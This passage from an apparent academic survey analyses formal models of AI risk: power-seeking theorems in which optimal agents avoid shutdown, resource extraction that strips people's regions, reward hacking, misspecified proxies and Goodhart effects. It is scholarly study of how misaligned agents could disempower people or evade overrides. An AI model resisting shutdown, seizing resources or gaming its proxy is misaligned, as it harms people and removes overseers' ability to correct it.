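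The proof of the third result compares two strategies. One extracts nothing and gets at most u elsewhere, plus the value of the region's best state. The other extracts resources and gets more than u + Δ elsewhere, plus at least the value of the region's worst state. Since Δ is the difference in value between those two states, the second strategy has the higher total. If u is 50 and the extra resources raise the total elsewhere to 60, an agent with Δ = 5 must extract them, because 60 is more than 55. With Δ = 20 the threshold is 70, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent extracts them.

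An agent can "extract resources" by doing very little. Putting one solar panel on a roof would count, and so would a fair trade, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to make whenever trading yields more than force. The theorems don't measure how much the agent takes or what condition it leaves the region in.

For that, the paper uses an example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means permanently disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, turning it into an X and releasing one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, and gives each region a weight.

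Suppose there are two regions of three bits each. People live in the first, which is 101, and the second is 000. If the agent gives the people's region a weight of 0 and the other a weight of 1, it burns all three of the people's bits and uses the energy to turn 000 into 111. If it gives the people's region a weight of 2, it burns bits in the other region instead and changes 101 to 111. In both cases the people lose 101, even if they preferred it.

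Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that the designers choose the weights and would naturally give the human region a large one, so resources would flow into it. This reply is incomplete because, as the example shows, an agent that puts a large weight on the wrong pattern still replaces the right one. But the model contains no human preferences, so it is an extra assumption that people want something other than 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares support this assumption only by remarking that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. In the terms of the argument for extinction, they assume A1 and derive something like A2 from it.

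The third theorem also covers the bank robbery, because an agent's scruples can be part of Δ. Whether those scruples restrain a very powerful agent depends on how much it could gain. If the gain from the people's resources grows without limit as the agent becomes more powerful, it eventually exceeds any fixed Δ. If the gain never exceeds 500 and Δ is 1,000, the theorem never applies, however powerful the agent becomes. For this reason, Thorstad suggests bounded utility functions as one remedy. He also suggests scaling down the utility of any act that people would probably judge catastrophic, but the agent's estimate of their judgement would be another proxy.

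### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes and does not need regions or an explicit list of resources. For example, an agent can either stop, which puts it in state A for ever, or go on to a junction, where it chooses to stay for ever in state B or state C. The agent is patient, so only the reward of its final state matters.

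Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going on is optimal with probability 2/3. If the junction led to 99 states instead of two, the probability would be 99%. For most goals the agent might have, the best state is on the side with more states, so the agent keeps its options open even though its goal doesn't reward doing so. This result depends on patience. A completely impatient agent compares A with the junction itself, and goes on only half the time if the junction's reward comes from the same distribution.

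Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from s, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change being in s already. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

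These numbers depend on the distribution. If we were certain that the agent's goal rewarded only A, A would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore replace the distribution with a symmetry argument. They start with any reward function, such as 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and consider every way of assigning the same three numbers to the three states. This set, which they call the reward function's orbit, has six members here, and going on is best in the four where A doesn't get the 3.

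The general proof compares the arrangements of rewards without listing them. Whenever stopping is strictly best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes going on strictly best. No two arrangements become the same one after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour going on as favour stopping. The same reasoning works in any finite Markov decision process where the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, provided the agent can't reach those options by some other route.

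A single exchange guarantees only that at least half of each orbit favours the side with more options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, combines several exchanges and raises the guaranteed share to three-quarters in a small example. In the case above, exchanging A with B and A with C gives the full 2/3.

Modellers often represent switching off the agent as a single state it can't leave, like state A. In such models, most reward functions make it optimal for a patient agent to avoid being switched off. In Pac-Man, for example, death leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. The follow-up suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying at once.

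Optimal agents do not necessarily seek power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3, because for most goals the more powerful state is a detour.

Another of their examples limits what the theorems imply about agents that learn by trial and error. Half of the actions at a fork lead left and half lead right. The left branch has two end states, which are equally easy to reach. The right branch has three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. An optimal agent has more power on the right, but an agent that has to discover the actions by trying them would almost certainly never find those two end states, so it has more power on the left. Turner's thesis,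 *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones in a later chapter. Optimal policies are the right ones to study for the limit version of Extinction-level Goodhart's law.

### From keeping options open to catastrophe

Turner has also proposed the catastrophic convergence conjecture. As Kovarik and colleagues summarise it, unaligned goals tend to have optimal policies that cause catastrophe, because those policies tend to seek power. The conjecture is close to the limit version, with "catastrophe" in place of "extinction", and the theorem doesn't prove it.

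Suppose A means that the agent is switched off, B that it runs a factory, and C that it has also dismantled everything around the factory. Avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 2/3, but the catastrophe, C, is optimal with probability only 1/3. The theorem would still hold if B and C were both harmless. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents. The conjecture also concerns unaligned goals, whereas the theorem counts every rearrangement of a reward function, including the ones people want.

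One could try to close the first gap by counting states. Suppose that the agent always ends up in a single state forever, that each of these end states means either survival or extinction, and that each survival state can be paired with a different extinction state. Swapping the rewards within each pair then shows that extinction is optimal for at least half of every orbit. Although this approach seems promising, because matter can presumably be arranged in far more ways without people than with them, its answer depends on how many states the modeller counts as extinction, as on the ten-square board with the red button.

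### What "most goals" leaves out

Thorstad challenges the counting argument with a variation on the shutdown problem. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland replaces A in the three-state case and contains 1,000 states, and the rewards are still independent, entering Dreamland is optimal with probability 1,000/1,002, or 99.8%, although the agent is no more useful or dangerous there than when it was off.

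A defender of the theorem can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to make them safe, or reply that any sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with that reply, but points out that accepting it means giving up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

The defender could instead favour goals with short descriptions, as Arbital's informal article *Instrumental convergence* does by referring to most "compactly describable" goals. This deals with Dreamland, because very few short descriptions distinguish one counted sheep from the next. But it also weakens the symmetry argument, which relies on every goal and its partner counting equally. In a model with a million states, specifying which two to exchange takes about 40 bits. If each extra bit halves a goal's weight,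 the partner may count for only a trillionth as much as the original. An exchange with a short description, such as swapping two identical rooms, takes far fewer bits, so the argument holds up best for natural symmetries.

Neither way of counting depends on how an agent gets its goal. Thorstad imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values describes a person who would rob her, but doesn't show that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. He argues that a theorem about rearranged goals similarly doesn't show that it would take luck for a reasonably trained agent to be content with being switched off.

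Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this, noting that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Suppose designers want an agent for which stopping is best. They succeed with probability 1 − e, and otherwise the rewards are assigned at random. With k states beyond the junction, the agent goes on with probability e × k/(k + 1). If e is 10%, this is 6.7% for two states and 9.99% for 999. Adding states can never raise it above 10%, so the theorem describes what happens after a failure, and the chance of failure has to be established separately. Premise A1, that every specification is imperfect, would put e close to 1.

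But in real failures, the agent's goal isn't drawn at random either. Thorstad cites an agent trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Its goal was wrong but closely related to the right one. A goal can be imperfect in this way and still rank stopping highest.

### Whether keeping options open disempowers people

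Thorstad objects that even if agents do generally keep their options open, this isn't catastrophic goal pursuit. In the theorem, power is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent that wanted only to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales would also want to be in a good position to do so. Avoiding shutdown enters the argument later, to explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't explain why an agent would try to do that.

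Thorstad draws here on the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who asked which intermediate aims we could expect agents to share if we knew almost nothing about their desires. On Thorstad's account, Gallow finds only a handful: preserving options, preserving current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving fewer others to interact with. That seems right for many goals, but the effect could be small compared with the options the agent would gain from people's resources. We would need a model that includes both effects to tell which is larger.

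Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises instrumental convergence and power-seeking in abstract decision theory. He concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has at least some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. One reason for caution is that POWER depends on the distribution of goals. For example, a laboratory gives more power than an army to an agent that might want any of a hundred discoveries, but less to one that might want any of a hundred territories, so we can't rank the two until we know something about the agent's goals.

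*The Veto Variable* (2026) offers a reply that doesn't count goals, so it avoids Gallow's objection to choosing a distribution over them. It treats people's ability to override an agent as a hindrance to the agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the incentive from premises about the agent's persistence. But the paper concedes to Gallow that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". If people's ability to override an agent would reduce what the agent expects to achieve by 1%, and removing that ability would reduce it by 5%, the agent has an incentive to remove the ability and a stronger incentive to leave it alone.

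That concession matters less for the limit version if premise A4 is right and restrictions such as an override fail against a sufficiently powerful agent.

### How the models fare against the conditions

The Bit Universe and the small environments that Turner and colleagues use as illustrations meet the conditions as follows.

| Condition | Bit Universe | Turner's small environments |
|---|---|---|
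| Accuracy aim (NC0) | Arguably | No |
| Non-primitive concepts (NC1) | No | No |
| Alterable environment (NC2) | Yes, except for the agent | No |
| Extinction outcome (NC3) | Under one interpretation | No |
| Fallible restrictions (NC4) | No | No |
| Formal solvability (FS) | Yes | Yes |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer the Bit Universe as a simple model of consuming and using energy, which describes how resources work, though crudely. The agent can burn or flip every bit, and a human region made up entirely of Xs could stand for extinction. But the label on that region is the model's only human feature, and a designer can attach any weight to it directly. A version where people cared about particular patterns of bits would come closer to NC1.

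The model has no restrictions that could fail. It contains no copies, and other agents can appear only as things whose responses the agent can already predict. The agent is outside the universe, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares call unsatisfactory because it gives the agent a special status in the laws of physics. For FS, their proofs determine, to within one bit, what an optimal agent leaves in a region it is indifferent to, provided the other regions start with enough 0s to use the energy.

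Turner's environments are a few states joined by arrows. They illustrate theorems rather than describe any particular situation, so they fail NC0. A designer can assign a reward to any state by name, nothing can be dismantled, and the terminal state represents the agent's shutdown, not people's deaths. Nobody in the model resists the agent, and the agent cannot alter its reward function.

The theorems are much more general than these illustrations. The symmetry argument covers every finite Markov decision process with the right structure, including ones far too large to solve, such as the 6 by 6 board with copies. If someone built a finite model that met NC0 to NC4 but failed FS, the theorem could still apply to it. The modeller would only have to show that the outcomes where people die include a relabelled copy of the outcomes where they live, and defend counting all rearranged goals equally.

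Exact copies are common in mazes and video games, which repeat the same room or square many times. They are much rarer in an irregular world. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness alone can make their similarity requirement hard to satisfy, and they leave outcomes that are only "almost similar" to future work.

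## Models in which the proxy omits or misjudges part of what people value

The theorems on power-seeking do not depend on where a goal came from. Other researchers start from a true objective, give the agent an imperfect version of it, and work out how true value changes as the agent optimises that version.

### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world by a list of attributes, each a number that a person wants to be as high as possible. Their model has four other parts:

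- The true utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A resource limit allows only states s with C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and rises with each one it includes.

A robot changes the state gradually, passing only through feasible states, and eventually raises the proxy as high as possible. The person can't predict anything else about the robot's route.

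Suppose there are two attributes, a and b, with a + b = 10. The true value is ln a + ln b, so each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, and the proxy is a alone. At (2, 8) the true value is 2.77. As the robot moves resources from b to a, the true value rises to 3.22 at (5, 5) and then falls. It is about zero at (9.9, 0.1), and it falls without limit as b approaches zero. Where the robot stops depends on the floor of b:

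| Floor of b | Final state | Final true value | Change from (2, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (7, 3) | 3.04 | +0.27 |
| 2 | (8, 2) | 2.77 | 0 |
| 1 | (9, 1) | 2.20 | −0.58 |
| 0.1 | (9.9, 0.1) | −0.01 | −2.78 |
| 0.001 | (9.999, 0.001) | −4.61 | −7.38 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles in some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

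The main theorem concerns how far the robot lowers the person's true utility. For any utility level u, let S be the set of all states that are within the resource limit and worth at least u, ignoring the floors. The theorem's condition is that S is compact for every u, meaning that it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend infinitely in any direction. This condition holds if and only if, for any proxy, any omitted attribute and any u, the robot eventually brings true utility down to u or lower, provided that the omitted attribute's floor is low enough.

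In the example, a state worth at least u must have ab ≥ eᵘ. Since a is at most 10, b can't be less than eᵘ/10, so the set is bounded and the condition holds. (Strictly, the theorem needs attributes that can take any real value, so the attributes here should be ln a and ln b, but the results are the same.)

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a case where the condition fails. The resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. For each unit the robot moves from x to y, the person loses 1 unit of utility and gains 2, however low x already is. If x cannot fall below −1,000, the robot ends with y at 1,005 and true utility at 1,010, so omitting x does no harm.

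The two examples differ in whether moving resources from one attribute to the other eventually stops raising utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by an attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase in the attribute divided by the resources that increase uses. In the logarithmic example, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b. At (2, 8) they are 0.5 and 0.125, so moving resources to a raises utility. At (5, 5) they are equal, and moving more to a no longer helps. At (9.9, 0.1) they are about 0.1 and 10, so moving more to a lowers utility. The set is compact if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources.

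The theorem also relies on C rising with every attribute, so that lowering any attribute always frees resources for any other. Because the model assumes this, it can't test premise A2, the similar claim that almost anything in the real world is worth taking apart for resources.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website's designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. An algorithm that maximises revenue plus engagement pushes those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. Utility falls no further because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing an attribute below zero would also use up resources.

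### Whether the omitted part matters enough

Neth has two objections to using compactness to explain when proxies fail. First, compactness doesn't guarantee harm, because the floors may be high enough to prevent it, as in the top row of the table. Second, it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than 0, the set of states worth at least 0 includes everything within the resource limit, and that set is unbounded. But an agent could still push true utility from near its maximum to near 0. Someone who gives extinction a finite value and thinks nothing could be worse therefore can't use the theorem.

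Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. The robot then never reaches any of those states, because it drives all omitted attributes to their floors. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor in the current state, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current one. The robot then leaves people worse off than when it started. In the table, a floor of 3 satisfies only Minimal Balance, while a floor of 1 satisfies both.

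Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it supports, but people can judge whether it holds without assigning a number to every state. They only need to compare today with a world where some attribute is as low as possible. This also suggests a similar argument about extinction. With any proxy that omits breathable air, everyone dies if the robot settles in a final state, provided that the lowest possible level of air is zero and the robot can always use air to raise the proxy. This argument only covers what happens eventually, and Neth notes that working out how soon requires further assumptions about the robot's route.

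### Holding things constant, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider three remedies, assuming compactness and that U and C are smooth, with U concave and C convex.

One remedy is to have the robot hold constant every attribute that the proxy omits. Suppose a + b + c = 12, true value is ln a + ln b + ln c, and the starting point is (1, 9, 2), where true value is 2.89. If the proxy is ln a + ln b and the robot must leave c at 2, it moves to (5, 5, 2), where true value is 3.91. With c fixed, every gain on the proxy is also a gain in true value. This remedy is difficult to implement because the robot has to preserve attributes that nobody has told it about.

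Another approach is for the person to check the robot at regular intervals and either send it a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case, the robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy before the next check, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities at that moment, small changes are then sure to raise true utility. The robot must also be slow enough for the person to update the proxy before the changes become large.

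Combining the two leads to the best possible state. In each round, the proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. Starting from (1, 9, 2), the robot lowers b to raise a, reaching (5, 5, 2). It then lowers a to raise c, reaching (3.5, 5, 3.5), and lowers b to raise a, reaching (4.25, 4.25, 3.5). True value rises from 2.89 to 3.91, then 4.11, then 4.15. Further rounds approach 4.16, the value of the best state, (4, 4, 4).

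Neth objects that doing this requires the person to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth's less demanding alternative is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse, then look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of the direction of change, but the agent must allow people to switch it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise say that the robot must not hinder a person who wants to change its proxy. According to premise A4, a sufficiently powerful agent will by default get round such a restriction, and their model cannot represent this.

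### Proxies that include everything but misjudge it

Neth also criticises the model for considering too narrow a class of proxies. A proxy can include all the right attributes but combine them too simply, as when someone who doesn't know the correct weights adds them up. It can also measure something that nobody values in itself but that usually accompanies what they value. The result about floors still applies to the second kind, because the proof doesn't use the true utility function, but proxies with the wrong weights need a different model.

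Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, provide one. They imagine researchers who train an agent until its value function g is close to the human value function f by some stated test, and then let it optimise the world. They define an optimiser as a rule that takes a target function, a starting probability for each state and an amount of optimisation power k, and returns new probabilities. It must satisfy these requirements:

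- With zero power, the probabilities don't change.
- The expected value of the target never falls as power increases.
- As power grows without limit, the probability that the target exceeds any given level below its upper limit approaches 1.
- The expected value of the target approaches that upper limit.

The last two are equivalent if the target function has an upper and a lower limit.

A value function g is η-catastrophic if the expected human value ends up at or below η as power grows without limit, for every optimiser and all starting probabilities. If η is the lowest human value in the model, g is called "catastrophic". g is not catastrophic if it ranks a good state and a disaster joint highest, because some optimiser will choose the good state. But if human values range only from 0.8 to 0.9, an agent that reliably brings about 0.8 counts as catastrophic, even though people might barely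 mind.

### A railway junction

In the finite framework of Cross and colleagues, X is a finite set of states, and f and g each assign every state a value between 0 and 1. The agent passes the test if g differs from f on at most a fraction β of the states.

Suppose people don't value all states equally and regard none as perfect, so f is always below 1. A catastrophic proxy then exists exactly when β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. If β is smaller, the proxy g can't differ from f in any state. Otherwise, g can differ from f in one state, so it could give the worst state a value of 1.

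For example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People most want both trains to go straight on, and if both turn, they crash. The agent's values are right in three of the four states:

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

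Cross and colleagues describe a Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e to the power of k × g and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the four states start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, about 70% at k = 10 and over 99.9% at k = 100. The expected human value falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then almost to zero.

With 20 switches there are more than a million states, so β would have to be below about one in a million to rule out such a proxy. The limit on β is looser if people regard some states as perfect. If f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must mark down every perfect state and mark up a terrible one. With 1,000 states, 50 of them perfect, such a proxy is possible only if β is at least 5.1%. This relies on the shared scale, on which the agent can't value any state more highly than people value a perfect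 one.

### A spike that testing misses

The continuous framework allows infinitely many states. Each is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, which could give the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The true value function f and the proxy g are both continuous, and each reaches 0 and 1 somewhere. The proxy passes if the probability that it differs from f by more than α at a randomly sampled state is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for every f, however small α and β are.

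To build g, the proof trims the highest and lowest values of f by less than α. It then adds a thin spike that rises to 1 at a state where f is 0, and another that drops to 0 at a different state, so that g still covers the full range. The spikes can be as thin as necessary to pass the test, and an agent with unlimited power ends up at the top of the rising one. If the spikes together have a probability of one in a billion, a million random tests would miss both 99.9% of the time.

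Such a thin spike is also hard for an agent to find. On Yudkowsky's scale of optimisation power, reaching a region with a probability of one in a billion takes about 30 bits. A stricter test can therefore increase the power an agent needs before these particular errors matter, even though optimisation in the limit is catastrophic under each test. Only a quantitative version of the hypothesis would reflect that improvement.

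The proof also depends on allowing the value functions to be arbitrarily steep. Suppose that neither function can change by more than 10 per unit of distance, and let α be 0.1. If f is 0 and g is 1 at the same state, the two must differ by more than 0.1 at every state within 0.045 of it. In one dimension that is at least 4.5% of all states, so a test with uniform sampling and a β of 4% would rule out every catastrophic proxy. In ten dimensions, however, a ball of that radius fills less than one ten-trillionth of the space, so the limit on steepness gives almost no protection.

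### The same attributes with different trade-offs

In their attributes framework, Cross and colleagues assume that training has made the agent care about everything people care about. Human value, U, and the agent's value, V, are continuous functions of the same list of attributes. Both rise with each attribute, so they can differ only in the trade-offs between attributes.

The agent then always ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a human value of η or less. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and whose proxy counts both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but which might still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

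How wrong the trade-offs must be to push an attribute to its floor depends on whether the proxy accounts for diminishing returns. In the earlier example, a + b = 10, each attribute has a floor of 0.1, and the true value is ln a + ln b. An agent that maximises w ln a + ln b stops where a = 10w/(w + 1). A weight of 2 takes it to about (6.7, 3.3), which has a true value of 3.10, and a weight of 4 takes it to (8, 2), which has the same true value as the starting point of (2, 8). It takes a weight of 99 to reach (9.9, 0.1). But an agent that maximises 1.01a + b, which has almost the right weights but ignores diminishing returns, goes straight to (9.9, 0.1) because it always gains by exchanging b for a.

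An agent of this kind never chooses a state that is worse than another in some attributes and better in none. If everything people value requires living people, extinction is such a state, so no proxy in this framework leads to it. A proxy could lead to extinction only if people value something, such as untouched wilderness, that could be greater in a world without people than in any world with them.

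### From some proxies to virtually any

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but the limit version of the hypothesis is about virtually any goal. They acknowledge that they haven't shown such proxies to be likely, and they describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result about every proxy in their class, but the class includes only proxies that omit an attribute entirely, and the result holds only when that attribute's floor is low enough.

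A catastrophic error can be possible but rare, as an invented rule for generating errors in the railway case shows. The rule picks one of the four states at random and replaces the agent's value for it with a random number between 0 and 1. Every resulting agent passes the test with β = 1/4. The crash becomes the agent's favourite state only if the rule picks the crash (a chance of 1 in 4) and gives it a value above 0.9 (1 in 10), which happens 2.5% of the time. The agent still prefers both trains to go straight in 75% of cases, prefers train 2 to turn in 20%, and prefers train 1 to turn in the remaining 2.5%.

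The proportion can be much higher in a larger world. Suppose there are 1,000 states, none worth more than 0.9 to people, and the same kind of error affects 50 of them, chosen at random. There is a 99.5% chance that at least one of the 50 gets a value above 0.9, so the agent's favourite is nearly always a random state. It favours a disaster about 1% of the time if 1% of states are disasters, and about 99% of the time if 99% are. The proportion therefore depends on how common disasters are among the states, as well as on how common errors are.

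Calculating the real proportion would require knowing which value functions training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest giving simpler functions a higher probability, since there is evidence that machine learning favours them. But the result would depend heavily on the language used to measure simplicity, so the calculation would still require knowing more about training. Other researchers have measured how often optimising a proxy does harm and how the size of rare errors affects the outcome.

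### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward function "hackable" if there are two policies such that one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy score can never reduce the true reward, even if the proxy is imperfect.

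In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If it also rewards the bedroom, it is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner values more.

This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and leaves the other rooms alone. Its expected score is 0.5 on both measures. If it cleans only the kitchen, it scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two measures rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can choose any random mixture of actions in each state, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically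 or one gives every policy the same expected score. The result still holds among policies that come close to the best possible proxy score.

If the agent has only a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy with a different ranking nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding a condition on how often, on average, each policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. These counts must not all lie on a single line, as they always do when there are only two policies. In that case, if the true reward prefers one policy, a proxy that isn't indifferent must either agree or reverse the ranking.

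A hackable proxy is a much less serious problem than a catastrophic one. If an agent values the railway states correctly except that it swaps the two in which one train turns, its values are hackable, but with enough power it still sends both trains straight on. A proxy that is within 3 points of the true value for every policy can easily be hackable too, but optimising it loses at most 6 points. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They add that policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward are often harmless. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a solution to climate change.

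They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the policies available or the amount of optimisation. One proposal, which Cross and colleagues also favour, is Taylor's 2016 quantilizer, which picks at random from a top-rated fraction of actions instead of always taking the best. If one action in a million is disastrous but has the highest rating, a maximiser always chooses it, while a quantilizer that picks evenly from the top 1% chooses it with probability 1 in 10,000. Because a quantilizer doesn't optimise to the extreme, the limit version of the hypothesis doesn't apply to it.

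### How the models fare against the conditions

| Condition | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Cross: finite | Cross: continuous | Cross: attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy aim (NC0) | Arguably | No | Arguably | Arguably |
| Non-primitive concepts (NC1) | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Alterable environment (NC2) | Yes, except for the robot | By assumption | By assumption | By assumption |
| Extinction outcome (NC3) | Under one interpretation | Not in the railway case | Under one interpretation | Under one interpretation |
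| Fallible restrictions (NC4) | No | No | No | No |
| Formal solvability (FS) | Yes, for simple functions | Yes, if small | Yes, for simple functions | Yes, for simple functions |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is a crude attempt to describe the incomplete objectives that people give to AI systems. Cross and colleagues present the finite framework mainly to introduce their methods, but they chose the continuous one because it can represent the positions of atoms.

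That choice also makes the continuous framework the only one of the four that clearly meets NC1. Nothing in a list of atomic positions corresponds directly to "happy" or "alive", and f can be an extremely complicated function of those positions. In the model with omitted attributes, the things people value are the basic elements. A designer could name any of them, and the proxy is incomplete only because the model limits how many the proxy can include. The attributes framework is between these two, because its attributes can be complicated functions of the underlying state, but the agent is given all of them directly.

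In each of the frameworks by Cross and colleagues, an optimiser can make any state likely, but it does so by shifting probability directly to the final state, without taking actions or gathering resources. A2 concerns an agent's reasons to disrupt its surroundings as a means to something else, which these frameworks can't represent because they model only final outcomes.

The continuous framework can represent extinction if some arrangements of atoms contain no living people, and the models with attributes can represent it if one attribute is the number of people alive. The railway crash doesn't represent extinction. None of the models has restrictions that could fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot always obeys the off signal, and nothing restricts the agent that Cross and colleagues describe once it has passed its test.

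The theorem about random policies by Skalse and colleagues holds in every finite Markov decision process, so it would apply to a finite model that met all the other conditions. But it would show only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, and neither policy need lead to anyone's death.

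## Models of how often, and how badly, a proxy's errors matter

Several researchers try to estimate how much harm an ordinary proxy does, which can't be inferred from a proof that a catastrophic one exists. They treat the proxy's errors as random and write M = G + ξ, where G is the true value of an outcome, M is its proxy score and ξ is the error. Some process generates outcomes at random, and the agent keeps only those that score above a threshold m. A higher threshold represents more optimisation power, and the researchers study how raising it changes the expected true value of the remaining outcomes, E[G | M > m].

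### Light and heavy tails

Suppose G and ξ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An outcome that scores 6 on the proxy then has an expected true value of 3, since neither part of the sum is more likely than the other to be large. More generally, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true value at score m, when both means are zero, as

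E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

This is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional case, in which harder selection keeps helping.

How often and how badly a proxy's errors matter depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if P(X > x), the chance of exceeding x, eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every t above 0. Otherwise the tail is light. A standard normal variable, which has a light tail, exceeds 10 with probability about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ and 20 with probability about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹. If instead P(X > x) = 1/x³, a heavy-tailed power law, the probabilities are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 8,000.

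If two independent normal variables add up to 20, each is probably about 10, but if two independent power-law variables add up to 20, one is probably near 20 and the other small. So when errors have a heavy tail and true values don't, an extreme proxy score nearly always results from an extreme error.

### When harder selection is useless or harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out several cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They use "weak" Goodhart's law for cases where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and "strong" Goodhart's law for cases where it is harmful. Their "weak" law is unrelated to the limit version.

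In their first case, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of it and follows an exponential distribution, which has a light tail. Once the threshold passes 1, raising it further does not change the expected true value, which stays at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1 and at 0.58 if the average error is 1.

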